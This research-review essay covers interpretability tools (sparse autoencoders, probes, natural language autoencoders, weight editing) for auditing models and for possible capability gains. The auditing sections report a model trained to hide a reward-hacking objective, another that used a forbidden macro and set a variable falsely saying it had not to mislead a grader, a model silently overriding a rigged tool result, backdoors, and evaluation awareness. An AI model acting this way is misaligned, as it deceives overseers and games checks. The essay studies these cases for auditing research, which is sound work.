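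There is also a simple reason to expect some loss. Writing Δ for the difference between the two averages, the earlier equation gives

Δh = DΔz + Δe

Decoding the difference between latent activations gives only the first term. If the reconstruction error differs systematically between languages, the SAE version loses that part of the signal. Keeping only a few latents loses more. Dropping these parts could help if they were noise, but the plain difference already averages out much of the noise.

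A direction that detects a concept well may still fail to steer the model. A commenter on Smith and colleagues' post reported that, in earlier experiments, linear probes were excellent classifiers but adding or removing their directions did not control the model, whereas differences between average activations worked for both classification and control. A probe can use any direction that separates the examples, even one that doesn't affect the model's output.

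Single neurons can also be used for steering. An MLP neuron always writes along the same direction w, so Shone and Dunlap added w to the stream as a ready-made steering vector. They found that neurons steered about as well as trained methods. Neurons did better here than at detection, which fits the view that a neuron's output is cleaner than its input. The result also makes training a dictionary harder to justify if steering is the only goal.

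### Finding hidden behaviour

Auditors look more broadly for anything a model has learned that its developers didn't intend. Researchers can test auditing tools by training a model to have a hidden objective and asking others to find it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the systems that rate models' answers during training, and to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated without knowing what it was. Three found it, using dictionary features along with behavioural tests and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, did not find it.

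This result was encouraging for dictionaries, but the teams that had one could also use other tools. Marks later pointed out that semantic search, which finds passages similar in meaning to a query, was a good baseline in the game. The training data contained documents relevant to the secret, so an auditor could find them without examining any activations. Marks concluded that understanding training data is easier than he had thought, and that tasks where interpretability beats other approaches are rarer. These conclusions depend on access to the training data, and an outside auditor will often have a model's weights without that data. Anthropic has since released an open replication of the model, so other groups can test their methods on it.

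In real audits, dictionary features have so far been most useful for checking an explanation. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic noticed that the model sometimes ignored a tool's output. In one test, a user asked it to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict.

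One possible explanation is that the model had worked out the answer before it called the tool. An attribution graph supported this. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active on the original problem, and when the model wrote its reply, it attended more strongly to this earlier answer than to the tool's result. The graph helped distinguish relying on an earlier calculation from inventing a result, two failures that look the same in the model's output. The reply was still at fault, since the instructions had told the model to report results accurately.

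Shone and Dunlap looked for hidden behaviour by comparing each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron before fine-tuning. They applied this to models that other researchers had deliberately given bad traits. Some had backdoors, behaviours that appear only after a particular trigger. Others showed emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. Still others had picked up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated outputs.

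Fine-tuning mostly reused the neurons' existing functions, so the older descriptions remained helpful, and the neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. Some of the methods work from the weights alone, so an auditor can look for a backdoor without guessing its trigger. But the comparison requires the original model, which outsiders, unlike the developer, often don't have. A trait that researchers added in one short round of training is also easier to find than one that developed gradually throughout training.

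### Describing activations in words

An auditor who uses a dictionary still has to work out what a list of active latents means. A newer method skips this step. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe an activation in a few short paragraphs and another to rebuild the activation from the description:

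h → text → ĥ, with loss ‖h − ĥ‖²

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) are trained on a model's activations, as sparse dictionaries are, but they have no fixed list of features. They also don't decompose the model's weights, so they belong to neither the dictionary family nor the structural one. An NLA consists of two networks. The verbalizer is a copy of the model under study that receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt. The reconstructor is a copy of the model's layers up to the point where the activation was taken.

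Starting directly from these copies produced nonsense because the verbalizer had never received such a vector as input. The researchers therefore first trained both networks on summaries of the preceding text, which was enough to explain 30 to 40% of the variance in the activations. Reinforcement learning then rewarded descriptions from which the reconstructor could rebuild the activation, raising the explained variance to 60 to 80%.

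The reconstruction loss doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so the two networks could in principle have developed a code. To test this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

The descriptions contain many false statements. Given a passage about Korean historical records, for instance, the verbalizer named a specific source that the passage did not mention. The error rate stayed about the same throughout training. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. An auditor can check claims about the text against the text itself, but has no such check for claims about what the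 model is thinking, which are the ones an auditor cares about.

The best evidence that the descriptions are useful is that they led researchers to a flaw in the training data, which they could verify directly. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and before the prompt gave any plausible reason to. This suggested that the model was guessing the user's native language from small cues. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and they found such examples when they searched.

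The audit of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, included a case in which the model used a macro in a task despite instructions not to, and added a variable indicating that it had not. The model didn't explain why in anything it wrote, but the NLA descriptions referred to a presumed grader and presented the variable as a way to mislead it.

### Whether the verbalizer reads or guesses

The verbalizer may draw conclusions that the model under study never drew, because it is itself a capable language model. This matters most for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. In one safety test, Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. It decides against blackmail and never mentions that the situation might be staged, but the NLA descriptions refer to a constructed scenario. The activations carry information about the story, and a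 verbalizer could infer from the story alone that it sounds like a test.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether this measure works as intended. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as aware if any of the descriptions indicated awareness. This rule could easily produce false alarms, because if the grader wrongly flagged 1% of descriptions, independently of one another, about 39% of transcripts would count as aware. But only 2 of 50 internal coding sessions counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The measure was higher on real evaluations, and making a scenario more realistic lowered it.

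These checks make random false alarms an unlikely explanation, but the verbalizer could still be guessing. A more realistic scenario also gives the verbalizer fewer clues that it is a test. Experiments that change the model's behaviour are more informative. In one, a user asks Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while a line of code in its instructions shows that even numbers earn a reward. The model almost always gives an even number and does not mention the reward.

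The researchers edited the NLA descriptions so that even numbers earned a penalty, then rebuilt one activation from the original text and another from the edited text. They used the difference between the two activations as a steering vector, adding it at a single token. Odd answers became much more common, and a random vector had a far smaller effect. The edit changed the description of the reward without telling the model which number to choose, so the description seems to have captured something the model was using. But the behaviour was sensitive to the exact prompt, and in a similar experiment on a rhyming poem, edits changed the planned rhyme only about half the time.

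NLAs also helped in a controlled comparison in which automated auditors investigated the model with the hidden objective from the 2025 game. Auditors with NLAs found the root cause more often than those with the baseline tools, and they could do so without the training data, which removes the advantage of semantic search. This is currently the best evidence that reading activations helps in an audit, although it comes from one deliberately misaligned model and from the company that developed the method.

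Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents NLAs mainly as more convenient than dictionaries and attribution graphs, whose outputs still need interpreting. But each NLA description requires a model as large as the one under study to write several paragraphs about a single token. Computing dictionary latents takes much less compute and gives the same result every time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that SAE features generally supported the NLA descriptions. In the tool case, they used the descriptions to suggest an explanation and the attribution graph to test it.

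### Editing the weights

If a subcomponent is a separate part of a model's computation, a researcher should be able to rewrite it and predict the result. Bushnaq and colleagues tried this with VPD on their four-layer model. As a proof of concept, they manually edited a part of the weights involved in predicting emotions.

The rank-one form makes it possible to say where side effects can occur. A subcomponent adds u(v · x) to its matrix's output. If a researcher replaces the writing direction u with u′, the output changes by

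(u′ − u)(v · x)

The edit changes that matrix's output in proportion to v · x, whether or not the text has anything to do with emotions. Only text on which v · x is zero is unaffected. If v · x is 4 on a sad sentence and 0.5 on a recipe, the edit changes the output on the recipe by an eighth as much as on the sad sentence.

This change could be harmful even if causal importance on the recipe were low, because a low value only means that the model doesn't need the old direction u there. Later layers may ignore u and still respond to u′. The side effects of a hand edit therefore have to be measured on ordinary text, ideally against the effects of briefly fine-tuning the model for the same purpose. They may be large, since in the deletion test on Qwen3-8B described earlier, most of the change fell on features other than the intended one. One successful edit in a small model shows that such edits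 are possible, but it is little evidence of how often they would work or whether they would have fewer side effects than fine-tuning.

Decoding tools can also help to evaluate other people's edits to a model. Unlearning methods train a model to forget dangerous knowledge, and developers usually measure success by the model's score on questions about it. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that had supposedly forgotten hazardous facts about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and the ones that generalised best seemed to work somewhat like backdoors. Testing a model only with questions could miss this, so tools that look inside the model are useful here. A probe could be an alternative to decoding tools for this task, because it can test whether the answers are still in the activations.

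### When nobody can train a probe

Many researchers accept that probes are better for known concepts and defend dictionaries as a way to discover unknown ones. Training a probe requires someone to name the concept and collect examples of it first, while a dictionary produces thousands of candidates without either step. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite Peng and colleagues (2025) to argue that such exploration can be valuable even if dictionaries do worse on a fixed prediction task. DeepMind's researchers largely agree, and describe debugging and generating hypotheses as the most promising uses.

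The argument correctly explains why a dictionary can lose to a probe and still be useful. But dictionaries still have to be compared with other discovery methods, such as clustering, reading the data, semantic search and asking the model questions, and several of their best-known discoveries look less impressive in that comparison. In the 2025 auditing game, semantic search of the training data was a good baseline. Kantamneni and colleagues used simpler methods to match the dictionaries' apparent success at finding spurious correlations and bad data. One respondent to DeepMind's post concluded that SAEs are, like clustering algorithms, a neat way to partly understand activations, and that nobody yet knows whether they suggest better hypotheses than techniques that require fewer resources.

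The weaknesses of dictionaries are also harder to notice when they are used for discovery. Tests on labelled examples will show gaps in a latent for a known concept, but an auditor never learns of an unknown concept if the dictionary has no latent for it. Rare concepts are the most likely to be missing, judging by how poorly rare latents reproduce from run to run, and a dangerous behaviour that ordinary testing missed is probably rare. A dictionary is therefore much better evidence that a model has some feature than that it has no others of a certain kind.

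A better test would give several groups of auditors the same model and the same amount of time but different tools, then count the real problems each group found and the false leads it followed. The comparison of NLAs with other tools comes close to this test. The evidence on dictionaries still consists mainly of individual cases.

Marks defends interpretability more for cases where people know what they are worried about but can't get data that isolates it than for problems that nobody anticipated, to which he attributes only about 35% of its expected value. His example is a classifier that predicts people's professions from short biographies and has learned to rely on gender, because the two were correlated in its training data. Using sparse feature circuits, his group found the latents that the classifier used, judged which ones concerned gender and switched them off. They did not need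 any examples in which the usual pairing of gender and profession did not hold.

Deleting gendered words from the biographies, a much simpler method, later turned out to do well on the same task. Marks says this makes him less confident that his method will work on harder cases. He still thinks interpretability could solve this kind of problem, and that almost no other technique could. Another commenter doubted that such problems would arise much in practice, because the effort spent on interpretability could go into collecting better data. Evaluation awareness may be one that does arise, because researchers can collect tests and real conversations but can't label an activation by whether the model believed it was in a test.

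## Whether decoding tools make models more capable

Developers could also use decoding tools to build better models. A tool helps with this only if it lets them build a more capable model, or an equally capable one with fewer resources, than they could have without it. If a linear probe or a day spent reading the training data would have produced the same improvement, the improvement should not be attributed to the tool.

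A tool could contribute in three ways, each of which calls for different evidence:

| Route | What the tool provides | What would show a gain |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | An insight that suggests a better design | The insight came from the analysis, the design beats well-tuned rivals, and its lead survives in larger models |
| Data and training | A way to choose examples or shape the training signal | More general ability than simpler methods of selection give on the same budget |
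| Debugging | A quicker diagnosis | Less time or compute spent fixing the same fault than developers without the tool need |

Changing a model's behaviour doesn't necessarily make it more capable. A model that stops mixing Chinese into its English answers is more pleasant to use, but it may not solve any problem it couldn't solve before.

### H3 and the induction task

The best-known candidate for an architectural gain is H3, a language model from 2022. Attention compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, tried to replace most of it with a state-space model (SSM), which keeps a fixed-size memory x and updates it at each token:

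xᵢ = A xᵢ₋₁ + B uᵢ

yᵢ = C xᵢ + D uᵢ

Here u is the input and y is the output. The amount of computation grows almost in proportion to the length of the text, but the SSMs of the time were clearly worse than transformers at predicting text.

To find out why, Fu and colleagues turned to research on induction heads, the attention heads that continue a repeated sequence. They tested small models on two artificial tasks. In the induction task, the model has to recall which token followed a special marker earlier in the sequence. In associative recall, it sees key-value pairs, such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", followed by the key "a", and has to answer "2". Existing SSMs did badly on both.

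The H3 layer contains what those tasks seemed to require. It computes three linear readings of the input, Q, K and V, as attention does, and combines them with two SSMs:

output = Q × SSM_diagonal(SSM_shift(K) × V)

The multiplications are entry by entry. In the example, the layer can find the value for "a" in four steps:

1. The shift SSM records the preceding token. At "2", the record contains "a".
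2. Multiplying this record by the current value lets "2" through and blocks "4", "3" and "1", which follow other keys.
3. The diagonal SSM stores "2" for the rest of the sequence.
4. At the final "a", the multiplication by Q releases the stored "2".

The design resembles the two-head induction circuit described earlier.

The table below gives the scores of two-layer models on the artificial tasks and the perplexity of 12-layer models with about 125 million parameters on web text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to guessing among 20 equally likely tokens.

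| Layer | Induction task | Associative recall | Perplexity | Perplexity with two attention layers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (older SSM) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 | not reported |
| Gated State Spaces (older SSM) | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100.0% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Attention | 100.0% | 100.0% | 20.6 | not applicable |

The case for calling this a capability gain from interpretability is fairly direct. Research on how transformers work had identified an ability, Fu and colleagues built a layer to provide it, and perplexity was three points lower than with the best earlier SSM. They then trained hybrids of up to 2.7 billion parameters that had lower perplexity than transformers of the same size and generated text 2.4 times as fast. When AI safety researchers discussed H3 in 2023, some treated it as the first real example of a previously theoretical risk.

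But the last column weakens the case considerably. With two attention layers kept, H3 beat the transformer by 1.0 points, and Gated State Spaces, which almost completely fails the induction task, beat it by 0.8. The design taken from induction heads therefore accounts for about 0.2 points of the hybrid's lead at this size. This makes sense because two attention layers are enough to form induction heads, so the other layers no longer need to. All the larger models were hybrids too. Some of the speed came from FlashConv, a faster way to run SSMs on graphics processors that is unrelated to induction heads.

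It is also unclear how much the designers needed the research. The associative recall test predates the study of induction heads, and someone comparing SSMs with transformers could have noticed the weakness without examining the internals of either.

### What became of the architecture

Later models replaced H3, whose two SSMs use the same matrices for every input. In *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling*, Somvanshi, Islam and colleagues (2025) trace how these models, starting with Mamba, made the memory update depend on the input, which lets a model keep some tokens and discard others. They credit this change, known as selectivity, with closing much of the remaining gap to attention on tasks that depend on content.

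The broader family has done better. Jamba, for example, has seven Mamba layers for each attention layer. Jamba 1.5 needs 9 GB of memory to store attention keys and values for a text of 256,000 tokens, compared with 80 GB for a comparable transformer. Somvanshi and colleagues consider this saving more durable than the reported speedups because it comes from the architecture rather than from particular software.

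It is hard to say how much of that saving came from research on induction heads. Tri Dao, who co-wrote the H3 paper, also co-developed Mamba, so some influence is likely. But SSMs were efficient on long texts before H3, and attention is still better at exact retrieval and associative recall, the abilities H3 was meant to supply. Research on induction heads seems to have contributed a useful test of new architectures more than a lasting design.

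In the 2023 discussions, sceptics made a similar point about interpretability as a whole. They argued that none of the capability advances researchers had credited to it had contributed to a state-of-the-art model or persisted as models grew. Some appealed to the Bitter Lesson, Rich Sutton's argument that simple methods that scale with compute eventually beat designs based on human insight.

### Attention sinks

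In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) argues that this record is better than sceptics admit. His examples are H3, BASED (another efficient model that drew on induction heads), an image classifier from 2013, and the "register" tokens that improved vision transformers. He also says that sustained study of attention, including attention sinks, has led to many fundamental improvements.

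An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that receives a lot of attention despite having little useful content. A simple explanation is that the softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to one, even when nothing in the text is relevant to the head. If 100 tokens all have a score of 0, the head copies a useless average of them. If the first token has a score of 10 instead, it gets 99.6% of the attention. If the head also copies almost nothing from that token, the sink effectively turns the head off, because the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

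Knowing this is useful to an engineer, because a program that saves memory by discarding the oldest tokens would discard the ones that heads use as an off switch. A designer could keep those tokens or give each head an explicit way to attend to nothing. Such changes plausibly helped, but Potts does not say by how much, or how long it would have taken to find them by trial and error.

He also replies to the Bitter Lesson, arguing that an insight can remove an obstacle to scaling without building human knowledge into the model. Early transformers labelled each position with an absolute code, and making those models larger would not have given them very long context windows. Researchers had to study what was going wrong and find encodings that scaled. His argument seems right, though he includes informal analysis and experimentation under interpretability. By that definition, nearly all careful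 engineering qualifies as interpretability, so the claim that interpretability improves models is hard to deny but not very informative.

Neither H3 nor the study of attention sinks required decoding features. The induction-head research treated attention heads as whole units, and H3's designers needed to know only the task those heads perform. Attention sinks are visible in a plot of where heads attend. Both examples support structural analysis in its simplest form, but they provide almost no evidence about sparse dictionaries or splitting weights into subcomponents. The 2021 account of induction heads also predates the toy models of superposition.

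### Predicting what a dataset will teach

Dictionaries connect more directly to training data. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (June 2026) uses a model's internal concepts to predict what training on a dataset will change. *Where do LLM values come from* explains that these concepts are labelled SAE features, so Goodfire's paper is evidence about dictionaries.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, to make the preferred answers more likely relative to the rejected ones. Before training, Goodfire runs the pairs through the model and looks for concepts that appear more often in the preferred answers. If the preferred answers contain more invented links, for instance, the trained model will probably produce more of them.

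The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in what the model learned (R² = 0.9). Most of the tests used Dolci, a public dataset of about 260,000 pairs, and models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. Goodfire also planted mentions of goblins in some of the answers, which made the trained model mention goblins in about half of its responses, even on unrelated subjects. The method identified the planted data and could remove the effect. The R² is impressive, but it does not cover behaviours for which the dictionary has no feature.

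Plain DPO on Dolci improved general performance but made models more willing to comply with harmful requests, often because the preferred answer in the data complied with a request that used a fictional excuse. The main practical result was that models trained with corrected data or a corrected training method improved about as much and kept their safeguards. Corrections for other problems worked less well. They made invented links only somewhat rarer, and models still responded to nonsensical physics questions with flattery.

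Whether this counts as a capability gain depends on what the developer would otherwise have done. Suppose plain DPO adds five points on general benchmarks but weakens the safeguards, while the corrected version adds the same five points without weakening them. The tool then adds five points if the developer would otherwise have abandoned the training run, but none if they would have released the plain DPO model anyway. Goodfire's comparison with plain DPO shows a safety gain at about equal ability.

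A simpler tool may do the same job when the problem is already known. Goodfire's *Probe based data attribution* used a probe to find the training pairs that taught OLMo 2 7B to comply with certain harmful requests. Removing those pairs and retraining reduced the behaviour by 63% without lowering general performance. Swapping their preferred and rejected labels instead reduced it by 78%, which suggests that many of the pairs were mislabelled. The probe outperformed methods based on gradients or a language-model judge and, once trained, cost a tenth as much.

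*Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* gives a reason for caution in its title. The researchers scored each of 25,000 training examples for its likely contribution to a behaviour, removed the top scorers, retrained the model and compared the result with random removal. Their methods included a probe, a language-model judge and variants of Goodfire's activation-based approach. The examples came from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates sample answers. Without rejected answers for comparison, the lesson in each example may be harder to isolate. A trait may also be spread thinly over the data. If 5,000 examples each teach it a little, removing the worst 1,000 leaves the other 4,000 in place.

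### Steering latents for reasoning

A latent that controlled reasoning would be a more obvious source of capability, since a developer could increase its activation. Researchers usually look for such latents by comparing activations on worked reasoning with activations on ordinary text. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which steering latents of this kind made models reason at greater length and with more confidence, neither of which is a gain in accuracy.

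In January 2026, they used the wording tests described earlier to check whether such latents track reasoning or only its typical phrases, such as "wait" and "let's break this down". For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 latents that best separated text with reasoning from text without it. They then inserted a few of the words that activate each latent most strongly into text without reasoning. Between 45% and 90% of the latents responded, depending on the combination.

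A language model looked for counterexamples for 248 of the remaining latents. For each latent, it wrote non-reasoning text meant to activate it and paraphrased the reasoning text that had activated it most. It found counterexamples so consistently that the researchers classified none of the 248 as genuine reasoning features.

Ma and colleagues also explain why a sparse dictionary might capture the wording of a reasoning trace better than its content. Suppose each trace contains a fixed cue of strength 1, plus content that varies from trace to trace and typically has the same strength. With the L1 penalty set at λ = 0.2, as in the earlier example, the dictionary drops any component below 0.1 and shrinks the others by 0.1, so the cue is recorded as 0.9. If the varying content is spread evenly over 100 directions, each component is typically about 0.1, and only 15% of the content's squared length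 survives. Over 400 directions, about 1% survives. This loss occurs even if the dictionary contains every direction perfectly. A real dictionary might have latents for common combinations of those directions, so they offer the calculation as motivation for their tests, not as a proof.

The standard is strict. The language model had up to ten rounds to find three counterexamples of each kind, and many good latents might fail that test. Running it on latents with an uncontroversial meaning, such as the one for Arabic script, would show how much the failures have to do with reasoning in particular. The tests also covered only individual latents, so reasoning could still be spread over many of them.

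The steering results look damning at first. They amplified the top three latents in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 chat model and measured its accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions:

| Test | No steering | Latent 578 amplified | Latent 1053 amplified | Latent 0 amplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 26.7% | 26.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
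| GPQA | 37.9% | 33.3% | 13.6% | 20.2% |

GPQA questions have four options, so random guessing would score 25%. Two of the steered models scored below that, which suggests that steering damaged their ability to give a usable answer. The researchers tried only one steering strength, which added twice the latent's largest activation on reasoning text. The experiment therefore doesn't support the idea that these latents improve reasoning, but it can't rule out a gain at a lower strength.

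A positive result would also need to be compared with simple changes to the wording, which Ma and colleagues note can substantially improve scores on these benchmarks. If amplifying a latent for "wait" raises accuracy, inserting the word "wait" might raise it just as much, without a dictionary.

### What a model developer did with its dictionaries

*Qwen-Scope* is the most extensive 2026 account of a developer using dictionaries in its own training work. The Qwen team released SAEs and also used them to address two faults. To reduce unwanted switching between languages, it added a term to the fine-tuning loss that penalises the latents for the unwanted language. To reduce endless repetition, it steered latents linked to repetition to produce bad examples, then used these in reinforcement learning.

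The second idea addresses the problem that reinforcement learning can only discourage behavior that appears in the sampled answers. If one answer in 1,000 gets stuck in a loop and the model writes 16 answers per question, about 98% of questions produce no loops. Steering makes loops common enough to train against. The natural baseline would be repetitive answers generated by a short program, though these might not resemble the loops the model falls into.

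Fixing repetition can improve benchmark scores slightly. If 2% of answers never finish because the model gets stuck in a loop, and half of those would have been right, removing the loops adds one percentage point. The fix makes the model's existing ability more reliable but doesn't add a new skill.

The team also proposes using latents to make evaluation cheaper. For each question in a benchmark, it lists the latents active at the last token. If new questions stop adding new latents, the benchmark is probably repetitive, and a smaller set of questions might rank models in the same order. One example pairs a problem about the percentage of spools of thread that are blue with one about the percentage of socks that are red, which uses the same arithmetic. This could save money when testing many models, provided that shared latents reflect shared skills rather than shared vocabulary.

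### Debugging, and what OpenAI's interest shows

*Qwen-Scope* also describes debugging a model that answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. Ranking the latents by activation turned up one for Chinese text, and suppressing it removed the Chinese. This was a convenient repair, but it explained little about the cause, because we would expect a latent for Chinese to be active on Chinese text. It would be more useful to find out what activated the latent.

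Goodfire's work on Dolci comes closer to that standard. Ai2, which makes the Olmo models and released the dataset, describes how Goodfire traced a loss of safeguards to individual preference pairs and tested corrections. The method also found something nobody would have designed a test for, a cluster of fan fiction about characters whose flatulence kills fish, which training had made the model more willing to write. But the researchers relied on the full training data, the intermediate versions of the model and the exact training recipe.

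These cases suggest that decoding tools can speed up debugging, but they do not measure the speedup. A proper test would compare the time and compute that two groups of engineers spend debugging the same fault, one group with the tools and one without.

Developers are interested in decoding tools regardless. In November 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire, an Anthropic-backed startup. OpenAI's leaders, including Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times while staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches that summer. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, whose essay on clean neurons appears earlier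 in this report. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, lists Goodfire as one of four outside assessors. The two companies agreed on a narrower role, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Goodfire's researchers will work inside OpenAI on "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment". The work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who are to use the findings to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

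A reported price of over $5 billion is good evidence of demand. It suggests that OpenAI expected the technology to become valuable, but not that the technology had made any model more capable. The timing suggests that OpenAI mostly wanted to understand and prevent failures. Its interest in Cammarata is also weak evidence about dictionaries, because he works on neurons.

Structural analysis has influenced model architectures through its findings about whole attention heads and attention patterns. Sparse dictionaries have helped developers inspect data and correct model behaviour, but there is little sign so far that they increase general ability. The newer structural methods have not shown either benefit, and weight-sparse training makes models need far more compute. Work on performance has also helped interpretability, since architectural improvements that others had made for that purpose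 made the neurons in Cammarata's retrained image network easier to interpret.

### Whether to publish

If decoding tools did speed up AI development, researchers who work on them to make AI safer would have a reason to keep some results private. Whether they should do so became a lively debate in 2023, partly because of H3. Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, two alignment researchers, argued that no single rule fits all findings. They recommended publishing most work widely, but showing anything with a high potential to advance capabilities to a small trusted group first. They also thought that a few findings would account for most of the impact, so five harmless minor papers tell us little about the risk of a major one.

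Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute supported interpretability research and wanted the field to grow. In 2023, he did not think it was close to producing significant capability gains. But he expected that if the field became successful enough to make a strategic difference to safety, it would find serious capability improvements first, and would need to work in private by then. He proposed a network of researchers across organisations who share results freely and commit not to use them to push the frontier. He also thought that keeping direct capabilities research private was much more important.

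Others replied that the spillovers had been negligible. One critic asked for a single state-of-the-art advance that transparency research had decisively influenced, and the only example he received was Hyena, a successor to H3. He also suggested settling such questions by measuring general ability and a safety property separately to see which one a technique improves. Goodfire's test on Dolci took this approach and found general ability about the same as with plain DPO.

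Supporters of publication also argued that secrecy slows the improvement of software tools, which get better when thousands of people use them, report problems and make small fixes. Because far fewer people worked on interpretability than on capabilities, they expected openness to help interpretability proportionally more. Opponents expected it to help capabilities more, because capabilities are easier to improve and more people are ready to exploit a new insight.

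The strongest answer to the argument from track record is that the tools of 2023 were too weak to help with anything. If understanding a network makes it easier both to align and to improve, we would expect a lack of capability gains from a field that did not yet understand much. On this view, people who are reassured about the risks by this record should also doubt the benefits for safety.

The tools of 2026 are considerably better, but their measured effects on general ability are still small, which modestly supports the view that the worry was exaggerated. Nobody has yet tested the case that concerned Soares, in which researchers understand a frontier model well enough to redesign it. In 2023, people mostly debated what safety researchers should let developers read. Now developers such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the Qwen team do much of the research themselves, and OpenAI is bringing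 Goodfire's researchers in-house. Withholding a paper would keep its findings from outsiders, but the companies best placed to use them to build more capable models would still have them.
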